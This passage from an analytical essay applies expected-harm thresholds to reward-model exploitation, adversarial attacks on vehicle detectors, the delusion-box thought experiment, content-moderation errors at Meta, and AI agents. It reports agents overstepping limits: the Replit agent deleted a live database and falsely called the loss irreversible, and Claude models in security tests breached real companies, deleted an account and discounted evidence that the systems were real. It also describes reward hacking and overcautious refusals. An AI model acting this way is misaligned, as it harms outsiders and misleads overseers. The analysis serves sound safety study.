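A planner that searches for a path encounters the classifier's mistakes by chance, but training can make it encounter them regularly. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. If the score comes from a fixed harm classifier, harm that the classifier overlooks does not lower the policy's score.

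Suppose a warehouse robot loses points for driving close to anyone its classifier detects, and the classifier misses people who are crouching. Detours around detected people take time, so the robot could learn to prefer aisles where people crouch to fill the low shelves. It doesn't need a concept of a person to learn this. The classifier might still detect 99% of the people in its original test images, but the trained robot would more often meet people the classifier misses.

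Researchers have measured this kind of exploitation in language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, let a large reward model with 70 billion parameters stand in for people's true preferences. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, optimized answers against the small models and had the large one score the results. The true improvement roughly followed

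$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the original one. Until $K$ reaches about $\log M$, more optimization gives better answers. After that the gain stops growing, and the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises this ceiling very slowly. Ignoring constants, it would take about a trillion comparisons to double the gain that a thousand can support.

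Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among normally distributed options using noisy comparisons, which is close to Smith and Winkler's setting. So chance selection may explain much of what happens in training too. The true reward can also fall instead of levelling off. In an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, which this one extends, it rose at first and then fell as optimization continued.

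Both experiments measured the general quality of answers and used a model's scores as the truth, so they are indirect evidence about harm. Some developers train a separate cost model to score how harmful an answer is, and both its false alarms and its misses can mislead training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes a common way of training cost models on pairs of answers, in which the model has to give one answer a higher harm score even if both are harmless. The policy may then learn to avoid that answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes examples of policies that exploited a reward model with overly cautious refusals. A policy that refuses everything can have very low measured harm and be useless.

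One remedy is to retrain the reward model on new human judgments of the policy's current answers, so that people can mark the mistakes the policy has begun to exploit. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the problem, but each round helps less than the last. The survey reports the same pattern in training methods that have no separate reward model.

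### Errors that someone causes on purpose

People can look for a classifier's mistakes too. Once they find an input it misclassifies, they can present that input whenever they like, so error rates from ordinary roads no longer apply, and neither does a prior based on those rates.

An attacker might make a person look harmless to hit, so that the car may drive into them. An attacker might also make an empty road look occupied, so that the car brakes for nothing and may get stuck or be hit from behind. Hitting a person is usually worse, but a harm-minimizing planner can make a phantom pedestrian easier to produce. The car in the first example brakes once the probability of a pedestrian exceeds about 6.6%. To hide a person whom the classifier recognizes with certainty, an attacker has to lower that probability from 100% to below 6.6%. To stop the car on an empty road, the attacker only has to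 make the classifier assign a harmless object a 7% probability of being a person. Raising the pedestrian's harm weight from 100 to 400 lowers the threshold to about 1.6%, which makes people harder to hide and phantoms easier to create.

Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of error outside purely digital tests. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues reduced the share of people a detector found by 43 percentage points in simulation, and by 35 points with a leading defense switched on. In a physical test, the detector missed the person in 70% of video frames, but the test used images on a 70-inch monitor, so it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a street.

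An attack can also change an object's apparent distance without changing its class. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) made real obstacles appear up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer to a commercial stereo camera, which judges distance by comparing two images. An obstacle that seems farther away lowers the estimated chance of a collision, so the planner can underestimate the harm even when the label and weight are right. One that seems closer can make the planner overestimate it. In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The defenses the researchers tried didn't work, and they propose a new one that looks for inconsistent depth estimates.

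Attacks that fool a traffic sign detector don't always work on a commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published methods for hiding traffic signs on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred the attacks to other recognition models. The other two combinations worked in all three attempts, both on the stop sign recognition of the same car, so one car model can be vulnerable even when the average success rate across models is low.

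Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if the sign disappeared for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that fakes a sign has to succeed only once. If the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack works 90% of the time at each, a hiding attack succeeds overall in 35% of cases and a fake sign practically always does.

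Wang and colleagues ran their tests at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure and recorded whether the car displayed the sign, not how it drove. They didn't test pedestrian detection, and their result may not apply to it. A car can safely keep a stop sign in memory where it last detected it, but a person moves, so the car has to update the person's remembered position. Phantom objects don't always work either. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) reports that a phantom stop sign with no movement didn't cause the whole system to fail. Tests of a detector alone are likely to overstate both threats, by an amount that depends on the car.

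### Changing what the system perceives

A system might also lower its measured harm by interfering with the measurement. If a robot is scored on the harm its own cameras record, it could get a perfect score by covering them.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They consider four kinds of agent. One seeks reward, one tries to reach a goal, one tries to predict its observations, and one tries to learn as much as it can about its environment. They argue that the first three would use the box, because it can show them a high reward, a finished goal or a perfectly predictable world. The knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using it, since it would learn nothing about the world outside from observations it wrote itself.

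For the reward-seeking agent, the argument comes down to an inequality. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the reward it would expect without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because the agent gets the full reward if the box is real. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

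$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If reward is 1 minus perceived harm and honest work would earn 0.8, the agent switches by the time it is about 83% sure that the box exists. An agent that expects to earn nothing from honest work switches by the time it is 50% sure.

An agent that minimizes the harm it will later observe can gain by not looking. Minimizing the harm it predicts in the world removes this incentive, because if the agent believes someone is in the road, covering its camera doesn't lower its estimate of what will happen to them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes objectives of this second kind, defined over the agent's model of its environment, but acknowledges that they need an accurate model. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. Changing the objective from observed to predicted harm doesn't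 prevent this kind of ordinary misclassification.

The delusion box remains a theoretical case. Ring and Orseau's agents are idealized, and the paper does not assume that any real computer could run them. The agents have also already learned that the box probably exists. The paper mostly offers "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. The driving planners in the earlier examples compare paths using current sensor readings, and they do not have the option of changing those readings.

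A weaker version is easier to imagine in a robot that learns by trial and error and can move its own camera. If it loses points for every person it sees close by, it could learn to point the camera at the ceiling. A designer could prevent this by using a separate camera, which the robot can't move, to score it during training.

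## Harm thresholds in content moderation

The filter in the opening example had to classify "Saturday we finish them off" as a threat or football talk. Large platforms have to make this kind of decision about billions of posts. Besides removing a post or leaving it up, they can show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer.

### From a score to an action

A classifier estimates the probability that a post breaks a particular rule, such as a ban on hate speech. The platform has already decided how severe a breach of each rule is, and its software may also estimate how many people will see the post. Thresholds based on these numbers determine the action. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software could remove a post that almost certainly broke the rules. Less certain cases went to human reviewers, in an order that depended on the severity of the harm, how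 fast the post was spreading and how likely it was to break the rules. Facebook's parent company, Meta, still listed these factors in 2024.

Schultz (2018), then Facebook's vice president of analytics, gave the company's formula for harm in *Hard Questions* as the number of views of violating content multiplied by the harm per view. Schultz said that views were easy to count, but that the company couldn't numerically compare the severity of different types of content, such as terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse, and ranked them by priority instead.

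Ranking the two mistakes by severity is not enough to set a threshold, because any threshold implies how many times worse one is than the other. If a platform removes posts that are more than 95% likely to break its rules and leaves up all the others, it treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a miss, which few people would defend for terrorist propaganda. The same threshold can be reasonable if less certain posts go to a reliable reviewer, because it then implies only that the burden of a review is a twentieth of the harm of a wrongful removal.

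The threshold also depends on a post's expected reach. Suppose a violating post does 0.1 units of harm per view, while removing a harmless post does 10 units of harm to its author and 0.001 to each person who would have seen it. If the post would get another 100 views, the platform should remove it when the probability of a violation is above about 50%. With another 100,000 views, the threshold is about 1%. It hardly falls any further after that, because the harm from removing a harmless post also grows with its audience.

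Demoting a post so that fewer people see it often isn't the best option. Suppose missing a harmful post does 100 units of harm and wrongly removing a harmless one does 20. Removing a post is then better than leaving it alone when the probability that it is harmful is above about 17%. If demotion prevents 80% of the harm but also does 80% of the damage of a wrongful removal, either removing the post or leaving it alone is always at least as good. Demotion is useful when it does much less damage to a harmless author. If it still prevents 80% of the harm but does only 10% of the damage, it is the best option when the probability that the post is harmful is between about 2% and 47%.

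Platforms can easily underestimate that damage. In a 2022 review for Meta, the consultancy BSR noted that Meta didn't notify users when it reduced the visibility of their posts. Users who don't know that their posts were demoted can't appeal.

### One violation in ten thousand posts

The most severe violations are often rare, so even a very good classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 100 of a million posts are violations. A classifier with 95% recall finds 95 of them, but if it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless posts, that adds about 1,000 more. About 91% of the posts it flags are then harmless.

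| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 violations | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless posts | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The classifier labels 99.9% of posts correctly, but only about 9% of the posts it flags are violations. A classifier that never flagged anything would label 99.99% of posts correctly.

Removing all the flagged posts can still be right. If the platform has to treat them alike, removal does less expected harm whenever leaving up a harmful post is more than about 10.5 times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one. That is surely true of child abuse images if the author loses only the post.

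Closing the author's account needs a separate threshold, because a wrongful ban does much more damage than wrongly removing a post. Suppose a wrongful ban does 100 units of harm, and leaving a real offender's account open does 200. The platform should ban someone only if the probability of a violation is above 33%. If the probability is 9%, it should remove the post and investigate before closing the account.

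Human review can provide the extra certainty. If reviewers recognize 95% of the violations and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless posts, they will confirm about 90 violations and 10 harmless posts. This holds only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the classifier's. A photo that the classifier wrongly flags as child abuse may also look like abuse to a hurried reviewer.

### What the classifier detects and who is harmed

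A moderation classifier labels a post, but the harm falls on the post's target, audience or author, so even a correct label may reveal little about the harm. The classifier may detect the same words whether or not the post does harm. Someone may use a slur to attack a group, or members of that group may have reclaimed it. A victim of abuse may post the abuser's messages to condemn them, and a journalist may quote a threat to report it.

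In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram for a breast cancer campaign called Pink October. The picture contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with visible nipples. Meta's nudity classifier removed the post, although the company's rules explicitly allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, found in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that the software had failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese on the image.

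The classifier correctly detected nudity in the picture, so a higher threshold would probably not have kept the post up. The software needed to distinguish medical nudity from other kinds. The company restored the picture in December, after the Board took up the case, but the campaign month was already over. The Board called the harm irreversible. It also noted that inaccurate enforcement mainly restricts women, because the rules treat male and female nipples differently.

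The company had learned of the mistake only through the Board. The Board recommended that the company continuously check a representative sample of its automated removals. These checks would reveal mistakes even if users never appealed.

Human reviewers can make the same kind of error. In a later case, two reviewers removed a post even though Meta's policy on dangerous organizations allowed reporting on such groups. Meta told the Oversight Board that it removes posts by default when the author's intent is unclear. It also prefers that reviewers not infer intent, because it considers this fairer and easier to apply at scale. But this default removes ambiguous news reports along with ambiguous praise, even though removing the reports does more harm.

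### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

BSR's review of Meta's moderation during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's software also detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Another was Meta's policy on dangerous organizations, which partly reflects US terrorism law and affects Palestinians more because Hamas governed Gaza.

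The missing classifier also meant that more violations in Hebrew stayed online. Although the same rules applied to both groups, one had more of its legitimate posts removed, while the other's violations were more likely to go undetected. Protection was unequal, as it is with pedestrian detectors that miss more children than adults.

BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect. The dialect is less common, and the training data came from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom may not have understood it. A classifier trained on such decisions can repeat the reviewers' mistakes, so agreement between the classifier and the reviewers is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

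People also made errors that did not involve classifiers. A contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags because a US Treasury list included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results.

Wrongful removals also led to penalties, or "strikes", that reduced the visibility of an account's other posts. Strikes can make small differences in accuracy matter much more. Suppose someone writes 200 harmless posts a year, every removal brings a strike, and five strikes bring a serious penalty. If the classifier wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts, and its errors are independent, about 5% of such users will get the serious penalty. If it wrongly removes 2%, about 37% will.

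BSR found no evidence that Meta had discriminated intentionally. It also cautioned that nobody knew how much content in each language broke the rules, so it couldn't determine the correct removal rates. It based its finding of over-enforcement in Arabic on internal data, individual cases and interviews. According to Lawfare, Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and was still assessing six. The recommendations included considering a separate classifier for each Arabic dialect and continuing work on one for Hebrew.

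### Accounts banned over child exploitation

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their accounts, often for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a 21-year-old Texan who suspected that Meta's software had mistaken a photo of her and a friend in bikini tops for a picture of minors. Meta never told her which post was the problem. It restored her account about seven hours after the BBC asked about it.

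A former teacher from London spent a month appealing against his Instagram ban. The BBC understood that a human moderator had checked his account and confirmed the violation. Instagram later apologized and restored the account, then banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions. He worried that the police would come to his door. Other people wrongly banned for various supposed violations lost photos, customers or contact with a cancer support group.

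Meta denied that there was a wider problem with accounts and did not comment on individual cases. Its reversals are good evidence that wrongful bans happened, but the complaints don't show how common they were. The base-rate example shows how an accurate classifier could produce many such bans if nobody checked its results. It is unknown whether this happened at Meta, because the company didn't explain what caused the wrongful bans.

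In June 2026, the Oversight Board decided its first case about an account ban. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) notes that Meta can permanently disable an account for a single violation if it is severe enough. The Board received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had banned them over child exploitation content they had never posted.

In the case itself, Meta had made the opposite mistake by failing to catch real threats promptly. An Instagram user had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta identified them as threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board agreed with the ban but criticized the delay. A lower threshold might have caught the threats sooner, but would also have caused more wrongful bans. Better classification or faster review could reduce both kinds of error.

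The Board also criticized the lack of intermediate penalties. Short of closing an Instagram account, Meta could only stop the user from broadcasting live, which many people never do. The Board suggested making accounts read-only for a set period. A mistaken temporary penalty would do less damage than a mistaken permanent ban, so a platform could justify using one at a lower probability that the user broke the rules.

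### Dialects and language models

Researchers had found similar problems with English dialects before BSR's review. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues showed that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Much of the problem came from the people who labeled the training data. When annotators learned which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were less likely to call it offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five datasets.

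*HateCheck* (2021), by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, tested four classifiers on specific kinds of posts instead of giving one overall score. Three of the four wrongly flagged most of the posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. All four are older classifiers, which relied more on individual words than current language models do.

Language models can use more context, but they differ in what they classify as hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes gave seven moderation systems, most of them based on language models, more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems' ratings of the same sentence differed considerably. An author's chance of losing a post may therefore depend on which model the platform uses.

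Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, one system found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the previous ones covered about 80 languages. Meta says the newer systems also interpret slang and regional code words better, but it doesn't break down the results by dialect or say how the systems handle reclaimed slurs.

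Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People will still make the final decision on appeals against account bans. This matches the base-rate example, in which banning an account requires much more certainty than removing a post.

Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how much violating content remains online, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If similar models both moderate posts and measure what remains, they may miss the same posts. Meta would then leave a harmful post up and also fail to count it as a miss. Having people label a random sample of posts would help detect this, if they understood the dialects the posts were written in.

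### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025, Meta decided to use automated enforcement mainly for illegal content and severe violations. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting. Its main reason was the number of mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that 10% to 20% of the millions of daily removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, not counting action against large spam attacks. Meta switched off some of its least accurate systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before removing a post.

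Under the expected-cost rule, less severe violations should have a higher threshold, since missing them does less harm. But Facebook had earlier planned almost the opposite. In VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*, a product manager at the company said it expected to use more automation for less severe content, especially if it wasn't spreading quickly.

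Automation makes sense for mild violations because a mistake does little harm, and for severe ones because a delay does a lot of harm. A platform can act quickly on severe violations by removing the post automatically, and have a person decide whether to ban the user.

FIRE, an American free speech group, welcomed the change. It called Meta's looser rules on subjects such as immigration and gender promising, and expected the limits on automated flagging to enhance them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence. The report based this forecast on Meta's announcement. Meta did not stop enforcing these rules altogether, but removals fell sharply. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook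 acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018.

A system that relies on reports can miss harmful posts, and its thresholds don't account for this. Someone has to see a post, object to it and take the trouble to report it. The target of an insult may do this, but a group of like-minded people may never report a post that incites them to hatred.

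Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By the middle of the year, the reduction was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, objected that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. This is a fair criticism of a count of mistakes, because a platform that made half as many removals at the same error rate would make half as many mistakes without getting better at recognizing violations.

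Precision, the share of removals that were correct, avoids this problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. These figures suggest a modest improvement since December 2024, when the estimate was 80% to 90%, although Meta may not have calculated them all in the same way.

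Even with precision this high, Meta counted over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Meta prefers to say that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, but that figure would be low for almost any filter because the great majority of posts are harmless and stay up.

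An average can also hide a very inaccurate classifier for a rare category. Suppose a platform makes a million removals with a precision of 91%, then adds the 1,095 from the base-rate example, of which only 9% are correct. Its overall precision falls only slightly, to 90.9%.

Precision also doesn't show how much harmful content a platform misses. For that, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content. It reported little change in most categories after January 2025, but violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception:

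| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | mostly new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to detection software |
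| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes and said it had taken steps to limit the increase. Because of the new labeling procedures, these figures can't be used to tell how much of the overall increase was real or how much the policy change caused. Nudity on Facebook, by contrast, fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, which Meta credits to language models.

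### What appeals can show

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions, first with the platform and then with an independent body. Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

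A platform that reverses 30% of appealed decisions may have a much lower or higher error rate overall. Suppose it makes 1,000 removals, of which 90 are mistakes. If 45 of the wrongly moderated users appeal, along with 105 whose posts were rightly removed, and the platform judges every appeal correctly, it will reverse 30% of the appealed decisions, although its error rate is 9%. If 500 removals were mistakes and the same numbers of users appealed, the reversal rate would still be 30%, but the error rate would be 50%. To work out the error rate, the platform would need to know how many wrongly moderated users never appealed.

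Independent bodies see an even more selective set of cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. When its staff could review the content, they decided as follows:

| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Platform was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove a post | over 2,100 | 63% |
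| Suspension of an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

In 70% of disputes over posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up, the centre disagreed with the platform's decision. This is good evidence that platforms leave up many posts that break their own rules, even after someone reports them. But the users and organizations that brought these disputes may have chosen the clearest cases, so the figure is weak evidence about reported posts in general.

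In 72% of its decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform didn't provide the content, so these rulings don't show that the platform was wrong. Most of them concerned account suspensions, where a mistake tends to do the most damage to the user. The centre also doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, so many of the people who complained to the BBC could not have used it.

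According to the European Commission, the act also requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation. Since the second half of 2025, they have had to use a common format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first of these reports from eight large platforms, along with 630 million records of individual decisions. All eight platforms had problems with consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports conflicted with what they had submitted to the public database of decisions. The median record from X arrived about 31 days after the decision, while LinkedIn's and Snapchat's arrived with practically no delay. Comparisons of error rates between platforms are therefore still unreliable.

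More complete reports would still leave out some of the harm. Appeals Centre Europe judges whether a decision followed the platform's own policies, and the Commission says platforms made 99% of their decisions in early 2025 to enforce their own terms. So a removal can count as correct even if the rule behind it does more harm than good. If the company's rules had made no exception for breast cancer awareness, the removal of the Brazilian post would have counted as correct.

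## AI agents that misjudge what their actions affect

An AI agent usually has to find out for itself what its actions will affect, whereas a content filter is given the post it has to label. The agent acts through tool calls, such as running a command, deleting a file or submitting a web form, and the same call can be harmless or disastrous depending on what it affects. For example, deleting a database named "orders_test_old" frees disk space if the database is a leftover copy, but destroys a shop's sales records if the shop still keeps them there.

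Before acting on a system, an agent needs to know whether it is real or simulated, whether it is live or a test copy, who owns it, and whether anyone can undo the effect. The agent rarely observes any of this directly, so it relies on names, its prompt and the text that software returns, all of which can mislead it. A developer may have named a database "test" and later put it into service. A "not found" error may mean that a file doesn't exist or that the agent lacks permission to see it.

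Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the database is live and a 50% chance that it has no backup. If losing the only copy of live data does 10,000 units of harm and the freed space is worth 10, the expected harm of deleting the database is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 250. With these numbers, the agent should delete the database only if the probability that it is live is below 0.2%, and the word "test" in its name can hardly justify that much confidence.

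Unlike a car about to hit something, an agent can usually stop and check what its action would affect. For example, checking when a database last received an order takes a second, so an agent that deletes live data has often failed to check as well as failed to recognize what it was deleting.

### Live data deleted

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an app he was building with it. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then wrongly told him that the deletion was irreversible, but he recovered the data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

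Much of what the public knows about the agent's reasons comes from its later messages, in which it wrote that it had panicked. A language model can produce an explanation like this whether or not it is accurate, so the messages don't show what the agent took the database to be.

In 2026, an agent deleted a real person's account during a security test that should never have reached a real system. This case is better documented because the agent's developer studied the complete record of the run.

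### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that the company's Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

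Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs. In a longer assessment on September 9, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A much wider search, through about 481 million records, found no others as severe. The models differed in how they treated the outside systems:

| Model | What it took the outside systems for | What it did when they seemed real or unrelated |
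|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | parts of a simulated internet | explained the signs away and continued |
| Internal research model | parts of a simulated internet | eventually recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | a real company taking part in the exercise | continued |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | machines belonging to the exercise | briefly considered that they might be unrelated, and continued |

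Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour later. They apparently all belonged to security firms that examine new software, and the model got into one firm's database. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. But it was in fact 2026, so real systems would have given the same year.

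Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company, whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, but it misjudged whose system it was allowed to attack. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted one user's account. The researchers later reopened the record at various points and questioned the model. It said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorized to be there. When they asked who had authorized it, it admitted every time that it had no permission.

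### A false belief or a convenient one

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By this account, the testers had given the models a false belief, and the models acted reasonably on it. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two possible faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The September assessment found both, which it called "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

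The July account relied on what the models wrote while they worked. Critics objected that this is weak evidence of what a model believes. Written reasoning can omit much of what determines an action, and a model under pressure to finish a task may produce whatever reasoning makes the next step look acceptable. In September, Anthropic agreed that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

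The expected-harm formula helps to separate these explanations. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to a system being real and belonging to an outsider, $w$ the harm weight if it is, and $v$ the value of finishing the task. The agent continues when

$$p\,w<v,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<\frac{v}{w}$$

If the harm is 100 and the task is worth 5, the agent should stop once $p$ exceeds 5%.

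An agent that has just read that it has no internet access may reasonably start with a low probability, say $p_0=1\%$. Each observation should then change it. Let $L_j$ be how many times likelier the $j$-th observation is on the real internet than in a simulation. If the observations are independent,

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times\left(L_1L_2\cdots L_n\right)^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for an agent that gives evidence its full strength. Suppose every observation is three times likelier on the real internet. An honest agent reaches 8% after two observations and stops. An agent that wants to finish the task might discount the evidence, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ below 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, its probability after ten observations is still only 3%, and it continues, whereas the honest agent's would be above 99%. The testers were responsible for the false starting point,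 but not for the discount.

Recklessness affects the other side of the inequality. An agent may estimate $p$ correctly but give so little weight to harming outsiders, or so much to finishing the task, that it continues anyway.

A defender of the July account could argue that the observations were weak evidence of being on the real internet, which is fair for a single website but much less convincing for Mythos 5's whole run. Security exercises often include realistic details, as Anthropic pointed out, so a realistic website may be only slightly more likely on the real internet than in an exercise. But during the run, the model tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and then looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. An exercise is unlikely to include all this, and the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

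### What changed when researchers changed the evidence

To look beyond the models' own statements, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the records with altered evidence. One restart began just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the next step toward the attack stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting on an honest false belief, changing what it said about the target should have changed what it did, so this result suggests recklessness.

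However, when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. It behaved as if its cutoff for $p$ in the formula were close to 1, which would mean that finishing the task counted for almost as much as the harm.

There is also good evidence that the model discounted what it saw. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding on the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, around the 1,400th. Over that period it kept seeing signs that the internet was real, so an honest estimate should have gone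 up. The answers did depend on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.

Another comparison is less convincing than it looks. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of output from the run on its own, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly treated the output as a sign of the real internet. But the copies saw none of the earlier text, which presumably included the statement that there was no internet access. An honest reasoner who had read that statement would also have judged fewer outputs to be real, though probably not so few.

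The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these its internal activity contained signs that the surroundings were real. The tools sometimes produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive by itself.

The models also seemed to become committed to what they were already doing. Mythos 5 never stopped in replays without a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. When the researchers inserted one, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since.

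For Opus 4.7, which already knew that the company was real, evidence of permission mattered far more than evidence of reality:

| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

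After the notice, nearly all the remaining actions only read data. A test of whether agents can tell real systems from simulated ones would have missed this model's mistake.

### The model that stopped

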